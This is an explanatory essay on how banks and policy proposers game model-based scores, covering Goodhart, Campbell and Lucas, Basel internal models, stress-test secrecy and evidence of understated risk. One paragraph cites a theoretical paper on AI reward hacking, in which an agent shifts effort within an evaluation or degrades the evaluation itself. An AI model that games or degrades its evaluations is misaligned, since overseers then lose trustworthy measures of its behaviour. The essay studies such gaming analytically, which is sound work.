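# Gaming Model-Based Scores in Regulation and Policy, and How to Harden Automated Scoring of AI Policy Proposals

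## What makes a model's score binding, and what counts as gaming it?

In the United States, the capital that a large bank must hold depends partly on a computer projection of its losses in a hypothetical recession. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. In 2026 Goldman Sachs needs capital equal to at least 11.4 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) divides this into 4.5 points required of every bank, 3.5 points for Goldman's importance to the global financial system, and 3.4 points that depend on the projection. That last part is 2.5 points for JPMorgan Chase, the legal minimum, and 11.5 points for DB USA, an American arm of Deutsche Bank.

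Most banks would like a smaller number, and a bank can get one by taking less risk, which is what the Federal Reserve (the Fed) wants. It can also look for ways to improve the projection without reducing its risk. The sponsor of a bill that must fit a budget has the same choice, as does a company that needs a good credit rating for its bonds. *Algorithmic Legal Metrics* (Burk, 2021) describes predictive algorithms outside finance that help determine who receives health care and social services. Researchers have also begun to build software that scores policy proposals about artificial intelligence, and anyone who submits a proposal could try to raise its score without improving the proposal.

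### From projection to decision

A simulator is a model that projects the consequences of a portfolio, a security, a bill or a policy and returns a number. The Fed's annual stress test is a simulator with two main inputs (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks supply data on their own finances and risks, mostly through regular reports, and the Fed supplies the scenario, which is the course of a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent while house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The models then return losses, revenues, expenses and a path for each bank's capital. FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports projected losses of nearly $708 billion across 32 banks in the 2026 test,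 with their combined capital ratio falling from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent.

No later event can confirm those figures, because the recession is hypothetical. Policy simulators have a similar weakness. A cost estimate for a bill compares the future under the bill with a baseline, the assumed course of events without it, and only one of those futures happens. A gamed score can therefore stand for years before anybody notices.

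A score's effect depends on a rule outside the model. An advisory score informs a decision-maker, who can ignore it. A presumptive score stands unless someone with authority sets it aside. In the US Senate, for example, a member can object that a bill's estimated cost breaks a budget limit, and the objection usually stops the bill unless three-fifths of the Senate vote to waive it. A binding score determines the outcome by rule, as with a capital charge or a pass mark.

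The stress test is normally binding, but the Fed can make it advisory, as it did in 2026. That February, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would leave each bank's capital buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new buffers with models that reflect public comments. It still ran the test. Kyle Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in June's test than in any other since a 2020 reform, but no requirement changed.

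The temptation to game a binding score is strongest where a small change in the score changes the decision. Of the 33 banks on the Fed's list, 14 are at the 2.5-point minimum, two of them only because no test has yet set their buffer. A bank at the minimum would gain nothing from a slightly better projection. Students of Soviet factories described this pattern of temptation long ago. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the forms of gaming that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood drew from that literature. Factory results clustered around the target. A wise director fulfilled the plan by 105 percent "but never 125%", because a big success invited a higher target the next year.

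Advisory scores can be worth gaming too. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, calculates the effects of parties' election programmes. Parties take part voluntarily and the results bind no one, but voters read them, so parties have a reason to seek good ones. Siegmann (2024), in *Doorrekening verkiezingsprogramma's moet worden herzien*, describes party teams that add clever measures, which he calls "free beer", to get good model results. One such measure is a higher tax on foreign companies, which brings in revenue while the model leaves out the harm to the country's competitive position.

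### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three different claims from the 1970s describe what happens to a number once decisions depend on it, though people often treat them as one idea.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when central banks were trying to steer their economies by controlling the quantity of money. Measures of money that had tracked the economy stopped doing so. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he allows that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened these relationships somewhat, but he was struck that the breakdown was worst in the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control, though he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". *Why machines will still not rule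 the world* (2026) points out that the version most people know, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later generalization by Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's original is narrower because it concerns a correlation that collapses under pressure from the authority that wants to use it, whether or not anybody cheats.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, formulated a similar law that accounts for cheating. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, claims that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more likely it will be to distort the process it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. The dates support them, since Campbell presented a version of his paper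 in Hungary in May 1974.

Campbell's best illustration comes from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the vote counts had far more elaborate safeguards. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had decided very little. He also gave an example of a measure damaging the process it monitors. American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved could offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell's evidence is, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal", but it links how much depends on a number to how hard people will work to distort it, which Goodhart's remark does not.

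Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticized the use of simulators to compare policies. Economists at the time estimated from past data how consumers and firms behaved, then ran the resulting model under different policies to see which did best. Lucas objected that the behaviour in the data was already a response to the policies then in force, and concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment is an example. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise cannot tell at once whether her goods have become more valuable or all prices are rising, so she produces more. A model fitted to data from such years will show that inflation raises output. But if the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and stop mistaking it for a rise in the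 value of their own goods, so the extra output disappears.

A model can forecast the next few quarters very well, as Lucas agreed the big models did, and still be useless for comparing policies. In his account, people adjust to new rules without lying or even thinking about the model. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, raised a related objection to banks' risk models, which is that the market data behind them depend on how people in the market behave. A scorer who wants a score to stay valid once it is used therefore has to allow for how people react to it. Economists and computer scientists have since built formal models of this problem. Lucas also suggested that reactions become predictable only when the public understands the rules, so policy makers who want to forecast them must take citizens "into their confidence".

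All three have exceptions. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a decision algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a good deal about how it works. Whether someone can game a particular score depends on what they can access and change.

### Five openings

Bambauer and Zarsky's *The algorithm game* describes scoring algorithms as attempts to estimate a hard-to-measure quality from proxies, and the people being scored as changing their behaviour in response. There are five places to intervene between the quality and the final score.

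1. Misreport the inputs. A bank records a weak borrower as a sound one, and the simulator projects too small a loss.
2. Reshape the scored object. A bank buys protection against a market fall just before the date on which the test reads its portfolio, and sells it just after.
3. Choose among scorers. A company shows its bonds to several rating agencies and hires the one that offers the best grade.
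4. Change the model's assumptions. An industry persuades a regulator to lower the loss rates in the model.
5. Frame the description. Gibberish essays full of sophisticated words earn good marks from essay-grading software, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* reports.

Strategic framing means choosing a policy proposal's wording, emphasis or packaging to affect its score, without changing the proposal's effects. It is easy to confuse with misreporting, which means giving false information, but every sentence of a framed description may be true.

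Misreporting is the only plainly dishonest form of gaming, and some writers exclude it from the definition. *Strategic Classification* (2015) defines gaming as the use of methods "not dishonest or against the rules" that bring an unintended advantage. A regulator has good reason to include misreporting, because a capital requirement based on a false report leaves the bank as thinly protected as one based on a clever trade.

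Changing the assumptions also differs from the other four because it damages the evaluation itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems, separates an agent that shifts its effort within a fixed evaluation from one that degrades the evaluation. A better evaluation helps against shifted effort but may be self-defeating against degradation, because a capable agent could do damage faster than anyone can repair it. The paper offers this only as a conjecture, but the distinction still applies to banks. A more detailed loss model makes it harder to arrange a portfolio around the model's blind spots, but it does not stop a lobby from getting the loss rates rewritten.

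### Where compliance ends

Randall Guynn, a lawyer who heads the financial institutions group at Davis Polk, thinks regulators use the word "gaming" too freely. In *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency*, Guynn (2019) argued that the Fed should publish its stress-test models. The dispute over publication lasted until the Fed's reforms of September 2026 and was largely about what banks would do with the knowledge. Guynn calls gaming "a loaded word" and says much of what people label gaming cannot be told apart from compliance. As an example, he asks whether it is gaming or compliance when the speed limit is 75 and cars travel at an average of 74.9, or even 79.9.

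Guynn is right about the driver at 74.9, though the driver at 79.9 is breaking the law, whatever the police tolerate. Someone who slows from 90 to 74.9 because of the sign is doing what the sign is meant to achieve, so she isn't gaming it, even if she only wants to avoid a fine. A driver who brakes for the speed camera and accelerates once past it is gaming it, because she improves the reading without making the road safer. Guynn accepts that a bank does something equivalent when it puts on a hedge for the test date and then removes it. He calls this "window dressing" and agrees that it would undermine the test if banks could do it without detection or consequences. He would punish it, and would also keep the details of the market shock secret until the date has passed.

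The Fed draws the line in much the same place. In the Federal Register (2019), it was concerned that banks might modify their businesses in ways that change the results "without actually changing the risks they face". *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) states the distinction more generally. A person's response to a scoring rule is improvement if it causes a positive change in the thing the score predicts, and gaming if it changes only the prediction.

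A bank that sells risky property loans and keeps the money in government bonds is not gaming the model, even if its only motive was a lower capital charge. A bank is gaming it if it swaps loans that the model rates as dangerous for equally dangerous ones that the model rates as safe, even if every report is accurate and every trade legal. Many real cases will fall in between, with the risk falling a little and the projected loss falling a lot. In those cases, the gaming is the part of the fall in projected loss that the fall in risk doesn't explain.

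This test for gaming is difficult to apply for two reasons. First, it requires agreement on what the score is for. Campbell describes contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to its items. The contractors argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal, so they had done exactly what they were hired to do. Second, as *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* acknowledges, the test for gaming requires knowing what the outcome would have been if the person had changed this feature and nothing else. A human reader can judge this for an essay in ten minutes, but for a bank it may not become clear until a recession. Gaming is therefore easier to define than to detect, and much of the evidence has to be indirect, such as a comparison of scores with later losses.

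### Three possible gamers

Three parties can influence a model-based score. The scored party, usually the one people associate with gaming, is the person or organisation whose portfolio, product or proposal receives the score. For a bill or policy proposal, this is the proposer. The scorer runs the model and issues the number, and it can have its own reasons to be generous, especially when the scored party pays its fees. The model owner sets the model's structure, parameters and baseline, so it can change every score at once even if the portfolios or proposals stay the same. One body may fill two of these roles. The Fed is both scorer and model owner in the stress test, as the CPB is for Dutch election programmes.

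A model owner's choices skew scores even when no one is gaming them. Siegmann notes that in the CPB's models, spending on research and development has no effect on the Dutch economy, so if a party proposes it, the party's results show the cost but not the benefit. He does not accuse the bureau of favouring anyone. Such a choice becomes gaming when the owner makes it to get particular scores, which outsiders can rarely prove. They can instead ask whether a change to the model made its projections more accurate.

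The same question applies when scored parties press the owner for a change. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve publicly invited comments on its 2026 stress test scenarios before using them, and the final versions were substantially similar to the drafts. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Fed will seek comment on its models and scenarios every year, under reforms it adopted by six votes to one in September 2026. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, and other trade groups had already gone further in a joint letter, urging regulators to consider the overall calibration of capital requirements, of which the stress test is one part. Lowering the test's loss rates would make the scores more accurate if the current rates are too high, but if they are about right, it would improve every bank's score without making any bank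 safer.

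## Did banks understate risk in the models that set their own capital?

The Fed builds the models for its stress test. For much of the rest of a large bank's capital requirement, regulators in many countries have let the bank supply the model that scores it. This practice comes from the Basel standards, which an international committee of bank supervisors sets and national authorities write into law. Economists can check the banks' predictions against actual loan defaults.

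### How a lower estimate saves capital

The first Basel standard, in 1988, gave every ordinary company loan the same risk weight, 100 percent. A bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or €8 for every €100 it lent to a company, however risky the borrower was. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to prefer them.

The second standard, Basel II, reached German banks in 2007 and offered an alternative, the internal ratings-based approach. Under this approach, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula turns that probability into a risk weight. In the basic version, regulators supply the formula's other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. A supervisor has to approve each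 model before the bank can use it to set capital.

Figures from Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, show how much a bank can reduce its required capital by reporting a lower default probability. If a bank makes an unsecured loan of €10 million to a company whose true default probability is 0.49 percent, the formula gives a risk weight of 73 percent, and the bank needs €585,000 of capital. If it reports 0.38 percent instead, the risk weight falls to 65 percent and the required capital falls by 11 percent, to €519,000. The same reduction of 0.11 percentage points would save far less capital on a loan with a default probability of 5 percent, because the risk weight rises steeply with default probability for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones.

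### The same borrowers under two sets of rules

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45, mostly large, adopted internal ratings. Supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. Between 2008 and 2012, a single bank could therefore hold some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates (model loans) and others that still had fixed weights (standard loans). The banks reported default probabilities for both groups, since they needed a record of estimates to get a model approved, but a lower probability reduced the capital a bank needed only for model loans.

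The averages for the 45 banks, in percent, were as follows.

| Year | Model loans: predicted default rate | Model loans: actual | Standard loans: predicted | Standard loans: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53 | 3.05 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| 2009 | 1.93 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.48 |
| 2010 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 1.73 |
| 2011 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 1.88 |
| 2012 | 1.60 | 2.13 | 2.37 | 1.93 |

Standard loans defaulted slightly less often than the banks predicted, while model loans defaulted more often than predicted in every year. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put this underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The yearly averages above range more widely, from 0.3 points in 2010 to 1.5 points in 2008.

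Averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of companies. The main test therefore compares loans to the same company from two of the 45 banks, one under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because loan contracts usually treat a company that defaults on one loan as in default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the probabilities reported for model loans were 22 to 29 percent lower than for the other loans, but recorded losses on the model loans were about the same or slightly higher.

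The shortfall was largest where a low estimate reduced required capital most. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans covered by banks' models into four equal groups by reported probability of default. In the group that looked safest, the banks predicted that 0.06 percent of loans would default, and 0.53 percent did, about nine times as many. In the next three groups, actual defaults were 4.5, 2.7 and 1.2 times the prediction. Honest mistakes could explain some of this pattern, because sorting by reported probability tends to put accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But if the mistakes had cancelled out overall, the highest group would have contained overestimates, and the banks underestimated defaults there too.

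Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year. For loans from banks with capital ratios above 16.7 percent, the shortfall disappeared and even reversed. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower probabilities. Larger banks understated risk less, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

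By a rough calculation, using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. About 70 percent of the increase would have come from the loans that looked safest. The banks that adopted internal ratings also expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, so the rule helped large banks grow at the expense of small ones.

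### Error or intent

The recession does not explain why defaults on model loans exceeded banks' predictions. Banks estimate default probabilities from past data, and the German economy shrank until early 2009, so predictions made in good years should have been too low. But the same banks' predictions for standard loans were not too low, and the gap on model loans persisted through the recovery. Poor modelling does not explain the gap either. Banks had to start with the portfolios where they had the most data, and the models for these loans were better than those for standard loans at telling future defaulters from other borrowers.

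The evidence that banks knew about the risk comes from interest rates. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on model loans and 7.9 percent on standard loans, although they reported the model loans as safer. This is suggestive, but the register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts. Their strictest comparison uses only 1,677 of almost 300,000 observations.

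Banks understated risk more on new loans after the reform. Their estimates for loans made in the year after it understated defaults by about 0.8 points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than their estimates for loans made in the year before. They did not lower estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, a change that a supervisor would probably have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks stopped entering unfavourable but subjective information, such as doubts about a company's management, into approved models. They do not allege fraud, but leaving out such doubts has the same effect as misreporting, even if every figure in the file is accurate.

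The evidence doesn't rule out another explanation, the "winner's curse". Suppose several banks assess a company and each makes a random error. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so its estimate enters the register. New loans will then look safer than they are, even if no bank intended this. The winner's curse fits the timing as well as deliberate understatement does, but it doesn't explain why banks would charge more for loans they believed to be unusually safe. The evidence that the capital rule distorted the estimates is therefore strong, but the evidence that bankers knowingly understated risk is weaker.

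Supervisors had approved all these models. They checked each one separately, often with few defaults to judge it by, and could not see the interest rates on the loans. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would change their behaviour in response to those too.

There is similar evidence from the United States. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied loans of at least $20 million that several banks share. US regulators collect each bank's risk estimate for the same loan at the same time, and the data cover 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same loans. The difference between low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value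 of a typical loan by a third.

The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos removed each bank's permanent characteristics from the comparison. A bank's estimates therefore moved with its own capital, so the link can't be explained just by thinly capitalized banks always seeing less risk. The link was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less and the bank has more discretion. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as one would expect if the banks priced loans using information they left out of their reports. A later version, Plosser and Santos (2018), *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, reaches the same conclusions.

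This study compares banks with one another rather than with later defaults, so by itself it can't show whether the low estimates or the high ones were wrong. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. The two studies also found different patterns. The German banks understated risk most on safe borrowers, which Behn and colleagues explain by the steepness of the formula's curve for those borrowers. In the American data, low-capital banks lowered their estimates most on risky borrowers. Plosser and Santos explain this by the flatness of the curve there, which means a bank must cut its estimate more to save the same capital. Because the curve's slope can be used to explain both patterns, it is weak evidence of motive. The link between understated risk and low capital is better evidence, since it appears in both countries.

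### Trading risk and the penalty for being wrong

Regulators have been able to penalize banks for bad predictions of trading losses because a bank learns its trading results every day, whereas loan defaults take years to accumulate. The bank reports its value at risk, a loss that its portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The capital charge is the reported value at risk times a multiplier, which depends on the number of exceptions in the past year. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, lists the multiplier as 3.00 for up to four exceptions and 3.40 for five, rising to 4.00 for ten or more.

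This penalty is mild. A bank whose true value at risk is €100 million has a charge of €300 million if it reports honestly. If it reports €70 million, its charge is €210 million until exceptions accumulate. It will probably have more than ten exceptions in a year, but even the top multiplier raises the charge to only €280 million. A bank can therefore lower its charge by greatly understating its risk, unless the supervisor makes it revise the model.

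Begley and colleagues found that banks understated their trading risk when they had less equity capital. A fall in equity led to substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, and their 2014 draft estimated that a fall of one standard deviation tripled them. Market turmoil could also explain this pattern, because it reduces equity and causes losses that even honestly built models miss. To separate the two explanations, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* uses a jump in the penalty schedule, where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly but market conditions do not. The paper also reports that the understatement was greatest when the whole financial system was under strain, so regulators had the worst information when they most needed it.

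Penalties could also work by pushing banks towards better models. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) tested this with hand-collected records of model revisions at 17 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2019. Banks that had understated risk more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that implied higher capital, though effective penalties should have made them more likely to switch. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, reported risk at the American banks in the sample fell by 35 percent, while under-reporting rose by 50 percent.

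A simple model by Sizova helps to explain why. A bank pays the penalty only if its investment fails, so a bank that cares only about its average result multiplies the penalty by the probability of failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the bank will report honestly only if understating its risk enough to save €1 of capital adds at least €100 to the penalty. A smaller penalty is enough for a risk-averse bank. Sizova concludes that the existing penalties would be appropriate for banks more cautious than real ones, and notes that the latest Basel standard halves the extra capital that exceptions trigger. Seventeen banks are a small sample, and they chose which revisions to disclose, but the result is consistent with the multiplier's arithmetic.

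None of these studies shows anyone changing a model to get a lower number, but a US Senate investigation examined such a case. In January 2012, London traders at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office were building a huge position in credit derivatives, and the office exceeded its limit on value at risk. At the end of that month the office adopted a new model, and its reported value at risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although it had not reduced the position. The trades later lost more than $6 billion, and the bank dropped the new model in May.

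The limit was the bank's own, not a capital requirement, but it worked as a binding score because traders were supposed to cut their risk if they breached it. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015), a theoretical study of which model a bank will choose to show its regulator, cites the episode as a good illustration. The episode shows how quickly a change of assumptions can produce a result that would otherwise require selling billions of dollars of positions, although one case can't establish how common the practice is.

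### The output floor

Regulators responded partly by inspecting more. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The Basel Committee completed Basel III the same year. According to Behn and colleagues, the package raises the lowest default probability that a bank may use, narrows its choice of estimation methods and adds an output floor.

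The floor limits the total benefit a bank can get from its models. Once fully in force, it keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets at no less than 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8 percent, its capital requirement is then €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion, and lowering the models' estimate further would not reduce it.

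Banks that are above the floor still have an incentive to understate risk. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49 percent on loans assessed with banks' own models and 61.6 percent on loans under the standard approach, a ratio of about 80 percent. The comparison is rough, because the loans differ and the floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets. But it suggests that a floor of 72.5 percent could fail to prevent a good deal of understatement.

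In late 2026 the two largest Western banking markets are moving in different directions. American regulators proposed a version of Basel III in 2023, but it failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Fed's own governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The regulators' new proposal, issued in March 2026, has no output floor, but it also removes most of the internal modelling that a floor would limit. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would stop using internal models for credit risk and apply standard methods, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. They could still use models for trading risk, with restrictions. The agencies expect large banks' overall requirements to fall modestly, according to a news release by the OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks. The proposal was still not final in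 July, when R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) appeared. Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) points out that it set no deadline for banks to comply.

The European Union kept internal models and has been phasing in the output floor since 2025, with temporary relief for some loans until the end of 2032. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, says the American decision to reject the floor has left the EU with difficult choices. By November the EU had several options for rewriting the floor. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, calculated that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce capital requirements the most by 2033, while changing the treatment of trading risk would help some banks and hurt others.

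Banks object to the floor because of the flaw in the 1988 standard. Fixed weights require as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, so a floor derived from them most constrains banks whose loans really are safe, such as well-secured mortgages, and gives them a reason to take more risk. European banks add that the floor would burden them but not their American competitors, though the American plan takes away the models themselves. Colliard's less obvious objection is that if a floor makes safe banks lend less, interest rates on loans rise, and riskier banks that are still above the floor gain more from choosing an optimistic model.

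These objections are reasonable if the models are accurate, but in Germany banks understated defaults most on the loans they rated safest. A bank that wants relief from the floor could support its case by publishing predicted and actual default rates for the loans it rates safest, over enough years to include a recession.

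## Does publishing a stress test's model let banks game it?

Because the Fed writes the stress test's models, a bank can't improve its score by lowering its own risk estimates. But the bank still chooses its assets, and if it knows which kinds the Fed's equations treat leniently, it can buy more of them. The Fed therefore kept most of the detail secret until October 2025, when it published the equations.

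### From a recession to a capital buffer

The Federal Reserve first chooses a path for the unemployment rate and then sets the other economic variables to fit, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Banks with large trading operations also face a "global market shock", a set of sudden price changes that the Fed applies to whatever they held on one chosen date.

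Twenty-one models then process the scenario and each bank's data. Many are regressions, which are formulas fitted to past data. The final models combine the projected losses, income and expenses to calculate the bank's capital ratio (its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) for each of nine quarters. The Fed assumes the balance sheet stays the same throughout, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending when the recession comes.

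A bank's stress capital buffer is the fall from its starting ratio to its lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its ratio falls from 13.0 percent to 10.2 percent and its planned dividends come to 0.5 percent, its buffer is 3.3 percent, or $16.5 billion. If it then swaps some loans for others on which the models project $1 billion less in losses, its lowest ratio rises to 10.4 percent and its buffer falls to $15.5 billion, ignoring taxes. Each dollar cut from projected losses lowers the bank's required capital by about a dollar, whether or not its real risk has fallen.

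Before 2019, the Fed described its models only in an appendix to the yearly results. In 2019 it began to publish more, including the main variables in each model and the loss rates for some hypothetical loan portfolios. The 2025 documents added the equations and their coefficients, the known limitations of each model, and the alternatives the Fed had considered.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American stress test was public from the start. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. A 1992 law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test and to disclose the model. Both companies were still passing the test in 2008, but that September the government took control of them because they did not have enough capital for the losses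 ahead.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen trace the failure to two causes. OFHEO never updated the model's equations or re-estimated them with new data while the rule was in force, even as the mortgage market changed, and the assumed fall in house prices was too mild. Both problems would have hidden the coming losses even if OFHEO had kept the model secret, so the case is poor evidence that publication leads to gaming.

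Publication may have contributed indirectly. Once a model is part of a published rule, the supervisor has to propose each change, take comments and answer them, so it is easier to leave the model alone. The Federal Reserve cites the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test as an example of a stale model, not in its discussion of gaming. A secret model can also go stale, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

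### When secrecy helps

In 2016, Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended keeping the stress test's model secret. He said that if it were fully disclosed, banks would take risks in areas the test captured badly. Banks replied that secrecy made the test a costly guessing game. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) built what they believe is the first formal model of the choice between secrecy and disclosure.

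In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because others bear part of the cost if the bank gets into trouble. The regulator prefers the risky asset only if it would hold up well enough in a crisis. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test, and a bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold. A bank that fails the test must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

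Suppose a bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, each for $100. The safe asset always pays $100. The risky asset pays $200 in normal times, but in a crisis, which has a probability of 20 percent, a good one pays $90 and a bad one pays $10. On average, a good risky asset pays $178 and a bad one $162, so the bank prefers either to the safe asset. But a bank left with less than $100 in a crisis does $350 of damage to the rest of the economy. Both risky assets carry this risk, at an average cost of $70. After subtracting that cost, a good risky asset is worth $8 more to society than the safe asset, and a bad one $8 less.

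The regulator's model gives each risky asset a high, middle or low estimate. A good asset gets these estimates with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a bad one with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent. A hard test passes only assets with high estimates, while an easy test also passes those with middle estimates.

Suppose 100 banks can buy a good risky asset and 100 can buy a bad one. Society gains $8 from each good asset bought and loses $8 from each bad one. If the regulator reveals its estimates in advance, every bank that would pass buys its risky asset. Under the hard test, 60 good and 10 bad assets pass, for a net gain of $400. Under the easy test, 90 good and 40 bad assets pass, and the net gain is also $400. This is gaming, because some banks buy assets they know are bad after learning that the regulator's model won't detect the problem.

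Now suppose the regulator keeps its estimates secret and failing costs a bank $150. With the hard test, even a bank with a good asset has a 40 percent chance of failing. Buying the asset would lose it $13 on average, so it stays with the safe asset, and society gains nothing. With the easy test, a bank gains $55 on average by buying a good asset and loses $65 by buying a bad one. Banks therefore buy only the good assets, 90 of them pass, and society gains $720 of a possible $800.

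Secrecy with an easy test works less well if failing costs banks little. If failing costs only $35, a bank with a bad asset can expect to gain $4 by trying the easy test. The regulator then does better to keep the easy test and tell each bank only whether its estimate is high than to return to the hard test, which would reject 40 of the 100 good assets. All the banks with a high estimate buy the risky asset, including 10 with bad ones. Among the rest, banks with a good asset have a three-in-four chance of passing and also buy, while those with a bad asset now have only a one-in-three chance and don't.

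The table shows society's total gain in each case.

| Regulator's policy | Failing costs a bank $150 | Failing costs a bank $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the estimate, hard or easy test | $400 | $400 |
| Keep it secret, hard test | $0 | $480 |
| Keep it secret, easy test | $720 | $400 |
| Reveal only whether it is high, easy test | $640 | $640 |

Leitner and Williams prove more general versions of these results. If the regulator can set the threshold freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure, because an easier test can correct the excessive caution that secrecy causes. Partial disclosure can be better still, especially when banks are keen to invest in the risky asset.

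The first result assumes that the regulator can fit the threshold to each bank, so it doesn't settle the question for the Fed. Leitner and Williams find that full transparency beats secrecy when one threshold must serve banks that differ enough. A test easy enough to encourage a cautious bank may be too easy to deter a bold one. The Fed runs the same models on every large bank, from credit card lenders to Wall Street trading firms, and one of its stated principles is to treat them consistently. The theory also takes the accuracy of the regulator's model as given, so it leaves out one of the main arguments for publication, that outsiders can find mistakes.

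The evidence that secrecy deters useful lending is also indirect. Leitner and Williams cite Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), which suggests that banks made fewer mortgage loans while they were uncertain about a coming mortgage regulation. The parallel is plausible, but the study concerns a different rule.

### Crowding into the same assets

Leitner and Williams study one bank at a time. Publication could also make banks more alike, which Rhee and Dogra examine in *Stress Tests and Model Monoculture* (2024). Each bank has reason to hold the assets that score well under the regulator's model. If the model is wrong about those assets, all the banks are exposed to the same mistake.

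Suppose ten banks can lend to hotels or warehouses, and the two kinds of loan are equally risky. The regulator's model projects losses of 4 percent on hotels and 6 percent on warehouses. A bank that moves $50 billion from warehouses to hotels reduces its projected losses by $1 billion without changing its risk. If all ten do it, each still looks sound on its own, but a collapse in travel would hit all of them at once. None could then easily sell its loans to the others, and they would all have less capital to absorb the losses.

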